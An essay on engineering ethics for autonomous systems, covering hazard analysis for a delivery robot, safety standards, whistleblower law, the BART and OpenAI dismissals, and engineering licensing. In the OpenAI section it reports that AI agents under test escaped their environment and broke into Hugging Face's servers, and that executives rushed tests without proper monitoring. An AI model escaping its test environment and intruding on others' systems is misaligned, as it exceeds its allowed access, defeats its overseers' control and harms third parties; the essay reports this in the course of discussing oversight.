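The usual method is hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could hurt people and decide what must be true for each danger to be acceptable. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a project that did this for drones that inspect mines. GPS does not work underground, and a drone that loses its signal could hit a wall or, in the worst case, start a fire or cause an explosion. The engineers assessed these risks and derived safety requirements from them. They also looked for failures that depend on one another, and tested the drone in a laboratory and a simulated mine. The project's main safeguard was a function that makes the drone retrace its path and land when something fails.

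For the delivery robot, suppose that low sun blinds its camera halfway across a road. The numbers below are invented, but the steps are typical:

1. **Describe the hazard.** The robot can no longer see people or traffic. If it keeps going, it may hit someone. If it stops, a cyclist may hit it.
2. **Estimate the risk.** Carmakers consider how bad the injury could be, how often the situation arises, and whether the people involved could avoid the harm. A robot that crosses forty roads a day will often meet low sun, and a cyclist coming round a corner may have no time to swerve.
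3. **Try to design the hazard out.** The company could keep the robot on one side of the road. Suppose it has customers on both sides and rejects this.
4. **Write the requirement.** If the camera gives no usable image for half a second, the robot must start leaving the road within another half second and come to rest on the pavement. It must succeed 999 times in 1,000, and may do nothing worse on the way than bump someone at a slow walking pace.
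5. **Choose a safeguard that meets it.** An automatic stop would leave the robot in the road. It needs a second way to detect kerbs and obstacles that does not depend on light, such as radar, and a simple controller that can creep to the pavement.
6. **Look for shared failures.** If the camera and the radar use the same power cable, one loose plug disables both. The radar needs its own supply.
7. **Test the result.** Engineers cover the camera at different points on a closed crossing, in rain and among moving obstacles, and count how often the robot gets off the road.

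Stopping is usually the right fail-safe response for a slow robot on the pavement, but on the road it adds to the danger. Moving slowly to the kerb also carries some risk. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that a fail-safe manoeuvre may itself cause a collision when other road users do not behave as the system assumes.

The designer also has to decide what happens after the robot reaches safety. *Automated vehicles* notes that ISO 23793-1 (2024) requires human interaction before an automated vehicle resumes operation. If the delivery company adopted the same rule, someone would have to check the robot, perhaps remotely, before it set off again.

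The analysis makes the paramount clause much more specific. An engineer who accepts the requirement in step 4 cannot also approve a robot that simply stops when its camera fails. She could still accept an alternative to radar, such as a remote operator with a separate camera, if it met the same requirement.

But somebody chose the figure of 999 in 1,000, and none of these standards would have set it for this robot. If the company had required only nine in ten, a cheaper device might have passed. AECL's risk estimates for the Therac-25 show how bad numbers can make an interlock look unnecessary. A reviewer should therefore ask where the numbers came from before checking whether the device meets them.

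### When a voluntary standard becomes binding

IEEE and UL standards are voluntary unless someone with legal or commercial power adopts them. Neither organization can order a company to take a robot off the street.

Legislators can give a technical standard legal weight by referring to it in a law, or by giving companies an advantage for following it. The European Union takes the second approach. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) explain in *AI Watch* that the European Commission asks European standards bodies to write standards in support of a law. If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it get a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but must then show that it meets the law. IEEE 7009 does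 not gain this status just by being a good standard, although European bodies can borrow from it.

A voluntary standard can be hard to avoid in practice. *Automated vehicles* describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as mandatory for showing that an automated vehicle complies with the current state of technology.

Contracts can also make technical standards binding. A carmaker can require its suppliers to follow ISO 26262, and a city can require a UL 4600 safety case before letting delivery robots use its pavements. The supplier or delivery company then owes compliance to the carmaker or city. A contract that makes a standard applicable to a design may also affect a licensed engineer personally, because NSPE's code lets engineers approve only documents that conform to applicable standards. Courts can use standards as evidence of reasonable care, which a later section covers.

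NSPE told the White House budget office that relying on voluntary standards would let AI developers ignore their technology's effects on the public. This criticism is unfair to the standards, since ISO 21448 is largely about those effects, but NSPE is right that developers can decline to use a voluntary standard they find inconvenient.

### Who writes the standards

Critics also object that companies help write the standards used to judge them. *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (2019) warns that organisations may influence standards to promote their own products and position. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, reports a complaint about how standards for the EU's AI Act are being written, covering the transparency of the process and the mix of experts on the committee. A company with a seat on such a committee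 could argue against an expensive safeguard before any regulator or court had considered it.

Defenders reply that standards bodies use open procedures and that engineers in industry know the most about how the machines fail. For UL 4600, Underwriters Laboratories convened a varied panel of stakeholders who proposed, reviewed and voted on material. Volunteers wrote IEEE 7009, which is free to read, and their working group is open to anyone interested. The group has also released a list of about 500 publications as its evidence base, although Wallace cautions that not every publication on the list necessarily influenced the text.

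These procedures make capture easier to detect, but they do not ensure that the public has much influence. IEEE approved the 7009 project in June 2017, expected to finish it in late 2019, and published the standard in July 2024. A large company can pay an employee to attend meetings for seven years, but few pedestrians' groups can. The risk of capture is therefore a good reason to treat a standard as a minimum, as UL does when it warns that its requirements may not be enough. It does not justify ignoring the standard, because a company that does so is usually left with only the rules it wrote itself.

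### Standards without an accident record

Traditional safety standards draw on long experience of accidents, which has taught engineers how lift cables and boilers fail. A system that learned its behaviour from data has a shorter record, and an update may change how it fails. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes assuring the safety of autonomous systems as an unresolved problem. Guidance is also slow to arrive. *Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Redfield, Mullins and colleagues, 2026) reports that IEEE's guide to verifying such systems was only approaching completion in June 2026, after six years of work.

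NSPE's guide supports requiring safeguards now, since it tells manufacturers to keep existing safety devices until the accident record justifies removing them. Engineers who don't know how a system will fail have reason to include a back-up that doesn't depend on that knowledge. The Therac-20's interlocks, for example, protected patients from a bug that nobody had found.

A safeguard for a learned system does not have to use machine learning. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, covers the use of non-AI safety functions to protect people from AI-controlled equipment. On the delivery robot, a simple circuit could cut the motor above six kilometres an hour, whatever speed the navigation software commanded. Engineers can test that circuit using ordinary methods. In one of the workshop's case studies, a robot that inspects nuclear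 plants, the proposed safety system is physically separate from the control system for much the same reason.

A fixed rule works best when a simple measurement can identify the danger, such as speed, force or distance from a person. The danger in a chatbot's answer depends on what the words mean and who is reading them, so a rule that blocks a list of phrases will miss most dangerous conversations and interrupt many harmless ones. A better filter will probably be another learned model, whose own failures engineers will have to find by testing. The lack of experience with chatbots therefore remains a serious objection to any standard that prescribes a particular filter, but it is a much weaker objection to requiring developers to identify foreseeable dangers, choose safeguards against them, and keep checking whether those safeguards work.

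## What an employed engineer must do when a safeguard is refused

Most engineers cannot order their employer to build anything. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot proposes the contact sensor and her manager rejects it because of the price. No single document tells her everything to do next, but NSPE's code and the opinions of its Board of Ethical Review together give a fairly clear order:

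1. **Object.** She tells the manager that the robot will hurt people without the sensor, and explains how.
2. **Put it in writing.** The Board expected a written warning even from the engineer who noticed the frozen sprinkler pipes. A dated memo also makes it hard for anyone to claim later that nobody knew.
3. **Appeal inside the company.** She goes to the manager's superiors, and to the directors if necessary.
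4. **Tell the client or the authorities.** She first informs her employer that she is going to do this.
5. **Withdraw.** If the company still insists, she stops working on the robot.

The order of the middle steps comes from an early NSPE opinion about a fully automated transit system. The system had failed its final tests, and the engineer in charge of the department reported this to his superiors. They told him the company would ship it anyway to meet its contract and would not tell the client about the failure. He objected, but the company shipped it. The Board held that he had to exhaust every appeal within the company, announce his intentions, and then give the client and the responsible authorities the facts.

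The engineer also had a duty of confidentiality to his employer, but the Board decided that rules protecting public safety take precedence. Although the opinion relies on NSPE's old canons, the current code leads to much the same result because it lets engineers reveal confidential facts when the law or the code requires it.

That engineer had an unusually strong case because anyone can check a failed test, whereas the robot's designer may have only a prediction. In the infant respirator case, the Board thought a threat to call the regulator was premature after one month, partly because the engineer might not have known all the facts. The designer would therefore do well to run the robot into a padded dummy a few dozen times before she appeals to anyone.

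She may also have trouble finding an authority to report to. Transit systems have regulators, but a city may have no office that supervises pavement robots, and the official who answers her letter may have no power to require a sensor.

An engineer who announces her intentions gives the company a last chance to fix the robot, but also a chance to fire her before she has told anyone else.

### The BART engineers

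Three engineers on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a commuter railway around San Francisco, faced this problem in 1971. The fullest short account is Unger's *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*. Unger is not neutral, because he led the IEEE committee that later supported the engineers.

BART's trains were to run at up to eighty miles an hour under automatic control. Westinghouse was building the control system as a subcontractor to a consortium of three large engineering firms. Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, worried that no systems engineering group was overseeing the development of the control and propulsion systems. Max Blankenzee, a young programmer analyst who worked with him, shared his concerns. Both told their managers, orally and in writing, and the managers told them not to make trouble. Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer who monitored the contractors' installation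 and testing, reported sloppy work, and his managers ignored him.

In November 1971 the three took their concerns, with written material, to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board of directors, and asked him not to name them. Helix raised the safety of the control system at a board meeting, and the board rejected the engineers' position by a large majority. Management soon identified his sources. In March 1972 it fired all three, without written reasons or an appeal.

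BART began carrying passengers that September. Three weeks later, on 2 October, a short circuit in a transistor corrupted a speed command, and a train that should have slowed down accelerated and crashed at Fremont station. A few people were hurt, and nobody died.

The crash supported the engineers' concerns, though Unger's phrase "decisively confirmed" is a little too strong. They had complained about oversight and workmanship, and nobody had predicted the failure of that transistor. But one faulty part should not be able to turn an order to slow down into an order to speed up, and catching such weaknesses is much of a systems engineering group's job. A committee of three distinguished engineers commissioned by the state senate later found the engineering of the control system below par.

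The three followed some of the steps that NSPE's Board prescribes. They objected in writing, and going to Helix was arguably an appeal inside the organisation, since he sat on BART's board. But they did not warn their managers first, as the Board's transit opinion would require before an approach to outsiders, and Bruder, a licensed engineer, had also telephoned the president of the California Society of Professional Engineers. It is hard to blame them for the secrecy, because BART could have fired them before Helix heard anything if they had announced the plan.

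Two members of the California society's local chapter reviewed the engineers' claims and corroborated the main points, and the society sent the state senate a report on poor engineering at BART. Then some of the society's officers, including the president who had asked for the review, accused the chapter of breaking an ethics rule against criticising other engineers. The society's board dismissed the charges and commended the chapter for protecting the public. But by the end of 1972 the society had dropped out of the affair, apparently because members who worked for the consortium had pressured it.

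### Dismissal and the courts

About a year after the firings, the three sued BART for wrongful discharge. Little law supported their claim, because most American employees work "at will", which means the employer may dismiss them for any reason the law does not specifically forbid.

IEEE filed a friend-of-the-court brief in January 1975, without formally taking the engineers' side. IEEE argued that an engineer's employment contract contains an unwritten term that the employer will not dismiss the engineer for trying in good faith to meet an ethical obligation to protect public safety. The argument is attractive because an employer who hires an engineer can be expected to know that the profession puts the public first. IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics* also connects the brief with the "public policy" exception to at-will employment, under which an employer may not fire someone for a reason that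 defeats an important public interest.

No court ruled on the argument, because the engineers settled soon afterwards for a reported $75,000. Each needed one to two years to rebuild his career.

Many state courts have since accepted the public policy exception, but they disagree about whether a professional code can establish public policy. In *Rocky Mountain Hospital v. Mariani* (1996), an accountant claimed that a health insurer had fired her for objecting to its accounting practices. The Colorado Supreme Court let her rely on the state accountancy board's rules of conduct. It required that such a rule serve the public rather than the profession, concern more than technical matters, and clearly require or forbid an action. The court would also weigh the public interest against the employer's need to make legitimate business decisions.

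The Michigan Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in *Suchodolski v. Michigan Consolidated Gas Co.* (1982). An internal auditor alleged that the company had fired him for reporting poor management, and he relied partly on the code of the Institute of Internal Auditors. The court held that a private association's code did not establish public policy.

The decisions can be reconciled fairly easily, because a public board had adopted the Colorado rules and a private body had written the Michigan code. The ACM or NSPE code alone would therefore give the robot's designer a weak basis for a lawsuit. If she holds a licence, a state licensing board's version of the same rule would be a better one. Colorado also requires the rule to give a clear instruction. "Hold paramount" is vague, but the rule about notifying someone when a manager overrules an engineer is specific. She would therefore have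 a better claim if the company fired her for reporting the missing sensor than if it fired her for insisting on one.

Professional societies could help by paying for lawyers or filing more briefs. IEEE once did some of this. In 1978 it set up a committee to advise and support members whose jobs were at risk because they had followed its code of ethics. It backed Virginia Edgerton, who had warned about New York City's emergency call system, and Salvador Castro, who had found a defect in an infant incubator. According to IEEE Spectrum, IEEE ended this support in 1998.

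Elden (2015), in *An Input to the Task Force To Restore IEEE Ethics Advice*, adds that in 2005 the board formally barred the committee from getting involved in disputes between employees and employers. Elden, a former committee member who was campaigning to reverse the policy, suspects that directors wanted to protect employers, but he offers no direct evidence of their motives. He also points out that in all three major cases, including the BART case, IEEE stepped in only after the engineer had lost their job.

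### Whistleblower laws

A whistleblower law lets a dismissed engineer sue without first persuading a judge that her profession's code is public policy. These laws vary in which warnings they protect. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry who report to a government agency or to someone with authority over them, but only if they reasonably believe that they are reporting a violation of the law. It does not protect an engineer who warns only that a legal robot is dangerous. New York also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI.

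SB 53, a California law of September 2025, partly fills this gap for companies that train the most powerful AI models (a later section covers the safety frameworks it requires). It protects certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law (text on FindLaw). They do not have to warn the company first, and they can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem.

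The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and pass reports to officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company, which holds most of the documents, has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard.

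The limits are serious, however:

- **Who can report:** The protection for reports of catastrophic risk covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this might mean much of the workforce or only part of a safety team. Contractors, who often test models for dangerous behaviour, get nothing.
- **What counts as catastrophic:** The danger must involve death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few listed ways, such as a model escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that encouraged a hundred suicidal users, one at a time, would probably not qualify.
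- **What follows:** The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has not broken the law. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although the employee can also sue for damages.

A federal bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would cover more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with sponsors from both parties, and the Senate referred it to a committee. It had not become law when Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) assessed it in July 2026 in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill would protect contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and they could report to Congress. But it would protect reports of a danger only where the company has failed "to appropriately respond", a phrase it does not define. An employer could argue that almost any response, even a token one, left the report unprotected.

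The bill also does not protect an employee who refuses an order. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add this protection, but only for orders that the employee reasonably believes would break the law. Even with their amendment, the bill would not protect the robot's designer if she refused to work on a legal robot with no contact sensor. So the law tends to give more protection to an engineer who reports a danger than to one who withdraws from the project, although NSPE's Board expects engineers to withdraw when persuasion fails.

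### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. That summer, AI agents the company was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the break-in.

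OpenAI says the three broke its rules on confidential information. A spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed this, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, says the company suspected them of passing model design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A September article about a new OpenAI model had prompted a search for a leak. The company's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged messages with Greenblatt, reportedly using a disappearing-message setting. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns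 or speaking out".

The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They deny being the source of the article and say it damaged their work. They say Korbak's job required him to talk to METR. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor. He believed senior staff supported this work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting, and when she later opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

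The messages are not public, so neither account can be checked against them. The two sides may agree on much of what happened but disagree about which outside conversations the rules allowed. The researchers complain that the rules were unclear and still developing during the Hugging Face investigation. If so, that is a reason not to dismiss people without warning, but it does not show that OpenAI's real motive was to silence them.

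The law would probably not have protected the researchers even if their account is right. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who explains that California protects reports to the government or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. Bullock thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety groups. This is understandable, since a company could keep few secrets if every employee could choose an outside confidant. But few government offices have METR's expertise, so an employee who wants to know whether a danger is real may be unable to ask anyone without losing legal protection.

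Giving outsiders approved access would reduce this problem. The researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot the company began in November with METR and three other organisations.

Another episode at OpenAI looks more like the refusal of a safeguard. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter by twenty House Democrats that gives this account, citing the New York Times. If the report is accurate, the two employees took the first step on NSPE's list, and the executives gave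 a reason that the paramount clause rules out.

### Blame without power

Critics object that codes of ethics put the burden on the wrong people. An engineer who cannot order a sensor must risk her job to ask for one, they argue, while the manager who refused it risks little. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023), a study of 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees who worked in software, gives this objection some support. Many participants could identify an ethical problem without help. Insecurity about their own position or the organisation's incentives stopped them from resolving it more often than a failure to recognise it did, even when they were fairly powerful.

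I would not conclude that individual engineers have no duty.

Each of these steps is within an engineer's power, so a designer who has objected, appealed and reported has done her duty even if the robot ships without its sensor. The blame then belongs to those who refused the sensor. But the NSPE code gives companies no matching duty to listen to their engineers, which is a good reason to put duties on companies as well.

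Defenders of codes, including Luegenbiehl and Davis, reply that engineers who share a rule have more power than one who objects alone. But a code can give them this power only if it influences what they do, and the best-known experiment on that question had discouraging results.

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in eleven short scenarios involving ethical choices in software work. They told some participants to consider the ACM code, compared their answers with those of a control group, and observed no effect.

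The experiment's choices were hypothetical, so nobody's job or safety depended on them, and a study of 168 people can miss a small effect. It also tested only a brief reminder, whereas Luegenbiehl and Davis's argument depends on whether engineers expect their colleagues to back them. Someone reading a code alone at a screen has no reason to expect that. The result is strong evidence against simply handing out a code, but weak evidence about what a group of engineers would do after agreeing to refuse.

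Google employees tried refusing together in 2018. Several thousand signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in 2025. The employees had changed company policy for several years but had no way to make the change permanent.

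Petitions are also easier to ignore than refusals to work. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed one called Pacing the Frontier. Platformer's 2024 commentary *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how companies commonly respond to open letters from safety staff by dissolving their team and announcing that safety is now everyone's responsibility. A company can do this when it does not need the team's consent to release a product. This would be much harder if the signatories included the people who have to approve the release, and if their replacements were bound by the same rule.

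## Licensing, and why most builders of AI fall outside it

Engineers who design buildings and bridges have a protection that the OpenAI petitioners lacked. Construction generally cannot go ahead without a licensed engineer's approval, and any replacement would also need a licence and answer to the same state board. Almost nobody who builds robots or chatbots has this protection, because most states let a manufacturer's employees do engineering work without a licence, and state boards have barely regulated software.

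### How a licence binds an engineer

Texas created its engineering board in 1937, after an explosion at a school in New London killed nearly 300 students and teachers. The law's stated aim, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, was that engineering should be "entrusted only to those persons duly licensed". Every state now has a similar law. An applicant usually needs an accredited four-year degree, four years of suitable experience, and passing scores on two exams, one on the fundamentals of engineering and one on its practice.

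State boards also adopt rules of conduct, which commonly repeat the paramount clause or something close to it. Unlike NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, a state board can take away an engineer's right to practise.

Responsible charge and the seal tie these rules to a particular piece of work. Responsible charge is the requirement that a licensed engineer personally direct the work, and the seal is a personal stamp that the engineer puts on the finished plans. Missouri's 1978 statute, which the Missouri Court of Appeals quoted in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), requires engineers to seal the plans they prepare or direct and provides that the engineer "shall be held personally responsible for the contents of all such documents".

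Under that statute, unlicensed assistants may do much of the work if a licensed engineer directs and checks it. An engineer who seals plans that she neither prepared nor supervised commits a misdemeanour. Sealing plans also makes an engineer responsible for the whole engineering project, unless she attaches a signed statement identifying the documents she vouches for and disclaiming the rest.

If an engineer breaks the rules, the Missouri board files a complaint with a separate commission, which hears the evidence. If the commission finds grounds for discipline, the board chooses the penalty, and the engineer can appeal to the courts.

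### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The best-known use of these powers followed the collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City on 17 July 1981. The walkways fell into a crowded lobby and killed 114 people.

In the original drawings, the fourth-floor walkway and the second-floor walkway below it hung from the same six steel rods, which ran down from the roof through both. The steel fabricator, Havens, found this hard to make and proposed two sets of rods, one to hold up the fourth-floor walkway and another to hang the second-floor walkway from it. The joints between the upper walkway and its rods would then have to carry both walkways, which doubled their load. If one of those joints failed, the structure would come down.

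Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, told a technician who asked about the change that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". He also assured an architect that the new arrangement was sound, though he had not done the calculations needed to know whether it was. His supervisor, Jack Gillum, had sealed the structural drawings without reviewing the one that showed these joints or making sure anyone else had.

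The two engineers had a second chance to find the problem. The atrium roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship, and the owner paid their firm to check the design of the entire atrium. Gillum promised to look at every connection in the hotel himself. The firm checked only the roof steel but then reported that it had found the walkways satisfactory.

The board revoked both engineers' certificates and the firm's, and the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the decision. The engineers had argued that one of their errors, failing to specify stronger steel for the rods, did not cause the collapse, since the rods held. The court replied that they could be disciplined as soon as their approved design went into the building, whether or not anything collapsed. A board can therefore act on a missing safety check before anyone is hurt, which may make licensing more useful than a lawsuit.

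The engineers also said that structural engineers customarily leave such joints to the fabricator. The court called evidence of custom irrelevant because the statute made the project engineer responsible no matter who did the work. Gillum was responsible for Duncan's failings as well as his own because his seal was on the plans.

The court accepted a fairly high bar for gross negligence, which the commission had defined as "conscious indifference to a professional duty". An honest arithmetic error would not have met it. But if a licensed engineer sealed the delivery robot's braking design and falsely said she had tested it on wet pavement, a board with Missouri's powers could revoke her licence before the robot left the warehouse.

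Someone would first have to notify the board. Missouri's board filed its complaint in February 1984, more than two and a half years after the walkways fell and well after federal investigators had published their findings.

### The industrial exemption

Havens, the fabricator that proposed the double rods, employed engineers who could design the joints. The board had no power over them because Missouri exempted full-time employees of manufacturers from licensing when their engineering related to making, selling or installing the employer's products, and the court applied the exemption to a steel fabricator's staff.

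Nearly every state has some version of this industrial exemption. In 2019 NSPE counted 53 states and territories with some kind of licensing exemption. Partly as a result, many engineers never apply for a licence. In 2001 about 40 per cent of American civil engineers were licensed, compared with only about 10 per cent of electrical engineers.

The exemption has a reasonable basis. A homeowner who hires an engineer to design a retaining wall cannot easily tell a good one from a fraud, so she relies partly on the licence. A car company can interview engineers, test them, and fire the bad ones. But this screening protects the employer. A cyclist who encounters the company's self-driving car did not choose its engineers and is no better placed than the homeowner to judge them.

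The robot's designer is almost certainly exempt from licensing if she is a full-time employee of the company that makes it. She could get a licence voluntarily, but the board's conduct rules would then apply to her, which might make her position worse. She would risk her licence by approving a dangerous robot, and if she refused, her employer could legally ask an unlicensed colleague to approve it instead.

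### The Merrimack Valley explosions

A state sometimes narrows its exemption after a disaster. Massachusetts did so in 2018, after an automatic control system raised the pressure in part of a city's gas network far too high.

The old iron pipes under South Lawrence carried gas to houses at about half a pound per square inch, and the pipes that fed them carried it at about 75. Regulators between the two opened and closed automatically according to the pressure they detected through small sensing lines. On 13 September a crew working for the utility, Columbia Gas, disconnected an iron main that a plastic one was replacing, but the sensing lines were still attached to the iron main. As its pressure fell, the regulators opened wider to restore it, and kept opening until high-pressure gas was flowing into people's homes. One person died, at least 21 went to hospital, and the fires and explosions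 damaged 131 buildings.

The regulators were working correctly, but they were responding to a pipe that no longer mattered. A robot might similarly keep steering by a camera that had come loose and was pointing at the sky.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates pipeline accidents, examined how the work plan passed review. According to its report *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018), the engineer who wrote the plan had no licence, had not looked at drawings of the sensing lines, and knew little about what would happen if they stopped reading the live pipe. The department that had the maps never reviewed the plan, because he did not think the work affected that department. Massachusetts exempted utilities from licensing, so no licensed engineer had to review the plan either.

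The NTSB concluded that a review by every department, together with a licensed engineer's seal, would probably have caught the mistake. This is plausible, but it doesn't separate the effects of the two remedies. The department with the maps might have caught the mistake without any seal, and a licensed engineer might have missed it by not asking for the maps. The better argument for the seal is that it would have made one named person responsible for requesting them.

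The governor signed *An Act ensuring the safety and soundness* (Massachusetts General Court, 2018) on 31 December 2018, less than four months after the explosions. It removed the exemption only for gas companies' engineering work that "could pose a material risk to public safety". The state's utility regulator decides which work that is. A licensed engineer must now stamp the plans for that work, but *Section 148* (Massachusetts General Court) lets the company keep them in its own files, where the regulator may audit them. The regulator did not issue its final rules until September 2021 (Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities, 2021).

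Other states were slower to respond. NTSB (2019) asked the governors of 31 states to end their exemptions for gas projects. One official complained in CBS News' *NTSB Recommends Stronger Gas Regulations After Merrimack Valley Explosions* that every state requires a licence to cut hair. NSPE reported early moves in Virginia, Illinois and Maine. According to NSPE (2019), a pipeline bill in Congress originally required a licensed engineer to approve certain gas work, but senators amended it to let any suitably qualified employee do so.

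The gas industry also objected to making a licence compulsory. Commenting on a proposal by the Massachusetts regulator, the trade association APGA (2019) agreed that people with the right knowledge should approve plans that affect a pipeline's safety, but denied that a licence was the only way to prove that knowledge. The association has a point about competence, because most states license engineers simply as "Professional Engineers" and leave them to judge which jobs they are fit for. An experienced gas technician may well know more about sensing lines than a licensed bridge designer does. But the technician has no licence to lose, so if his manager tells him to approve a plan by Friday, all he has at stake is his job, which the manager controls.

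Apart from licensing, the NTSB also asked the federal pipeline regulator to require protection against excess pressure that no single mistake or broken part could defeat. Such a safeguard would have protected the houses in Lawrence even if every reviewer had missed the sensing lines. Columbia Gas had once used a cruder safeguard, a technician who watched a pressure gauge during this kind of work. The company dropped the practice about four years before the explosions and could not explain why.

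### Software and the word "engineer"

In June 1998 the Texas board recognised software engineering as a branch of engineering in which it could issue licences. Supporters hoped to improve how companies developed software. The board also had a practical problem, because Texas law reserves the title "engineer" for licence holders and thousands of programmers were already using it.

California had a similar rule. Cem Kaner, a lawyer and software tester, had earned the title "quality engineer" from a professional society. He writes in *Computer Malpractice* (1996) that he took it off his stationery after discovering that using it could bring a fine of up to $1,000 and three months in the county jail.

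Canadian provinces reserve the title too. Alberta's regulator went to court to stop a software company, Jobber, from using the title "software engineer" for unlicensed staff. A judge refused the request in 2023, and the province then changed its law to let software workers use the title. These disputes have little bearing on safety, because a company that loses one can call its staff "developers" and go on writing the same code.

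The more important argument was over whether licensing would make dangerous software safer. ACM's council opposed licensing in 1999, and in 2000 it withdrew from a joint project with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the project had become a campaign for licensing. ACM also set up a task force on software that can kill people, chaired by John Knight and Nancy Leveson. Leveson took software accidents seriously and had investigated the Therac-25. Even so, the task force unanimously concluded that licensing would be impractical and would do little for the public, as she and Knight explained in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002).

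Some of their reasons concerned the exams. The first exam tested chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which few programmers study. All the questions were multiple choice because candidates had challenged subjective marking in court. Knight and Leveson doubted that such questions could test judgment about safety-critical software. A state could fix these problems by writing a better exam.

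Two other reasons were more fundamental. Engineers had no agreed body of knowledge about how to build safety-critical software, so a licensing exam would have had nothing settled to test. The industrial exemption also covered nearly everyone who wrote such software, so consultants and teachers would have needed licences while the employees who programmed radiation machines would not.

Experience in Texas supported them. Ken Kennedy and Moshe Vardi, two computer scientists at Rice University, wrote in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* (2002) that four years of licensing had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". Not one student had asked them about it. They admit they had been sceptical from the start, but their former students at Texas software companies also told them that licensing had had practically no effect. The only change they reported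 was that Rice had renamed its software engineering course "software construction".

A national exam in software engineering followed in 2013. NCEES, the council that writes licensing exams for the state boards, gave it five times, to 81 candidates in all, before deciding to end it after April 2019. In April 2017, 15 people took it for the first time, while 317 took the chemical engineering exam for the first time. Tim Miller, an NCEES official, gave two explanations in NSPE (2018): few software graduates were taking the fundamentals exam that comes first, and people have little reason to take an exam in a field "if the boards aren't regulating" it. IEEE-USA, the American arm of IEEE, also blamed the fundamentals exam, and referred candidates who could pass it to the computer engineering exam, which covers software embedded in machines.

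The national exam mostly showed that programmers did not want an optional credential. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if a company needed a licensed engineer's signature before it could release a product.

### A proposal to license AI engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, would make the licence compulsory. In a 2025 article in the *Washington University Law Review*, Sharma argues that dangerous AI products come from bad engineering decisions, and that the law should regulate the people making those decisions before they build the product. One example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced for COVID-19 within months, some in four weeks or less. Hospitals used them on patients, and reviewers later found basic errors in how the developers had trained or tested them.

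Under the proposal, anyone who builds commercial AI products would need a federal licence. Applicants would have to study at accredited universities, take courses on safety and ethics, and demonstrate their competence. A licensing board would decide what counts as AI engineering. Training a model certainly would count, but Sharma leaves open whether collecting the data or testing the model would. Academic research and volunteers' open-source work would not require a licence, much as a doctor who studies a drug in a laboratory is not practising medicine.

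Under Sharma's proposal, professional bodies would write detailed technical standards for each use of AI. The model is the American psychiatrists' diagnostic manual, which thousands of experts worked on for six years. Sharma finds ACM's code of ethics "threadbare" by comparison. Engineers who ignored the standards could face fines, retraining, suspension or the loss of their licence. They could also be sued for malpractice, which the next section covers.

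Sharma draws on the Hyatt case to suggest that whoever gives an AI product final approval should be responsible for every part of it, from the training data to the safety tests. The approver could then no longer excuse a failure by blaming a component that someone else made.

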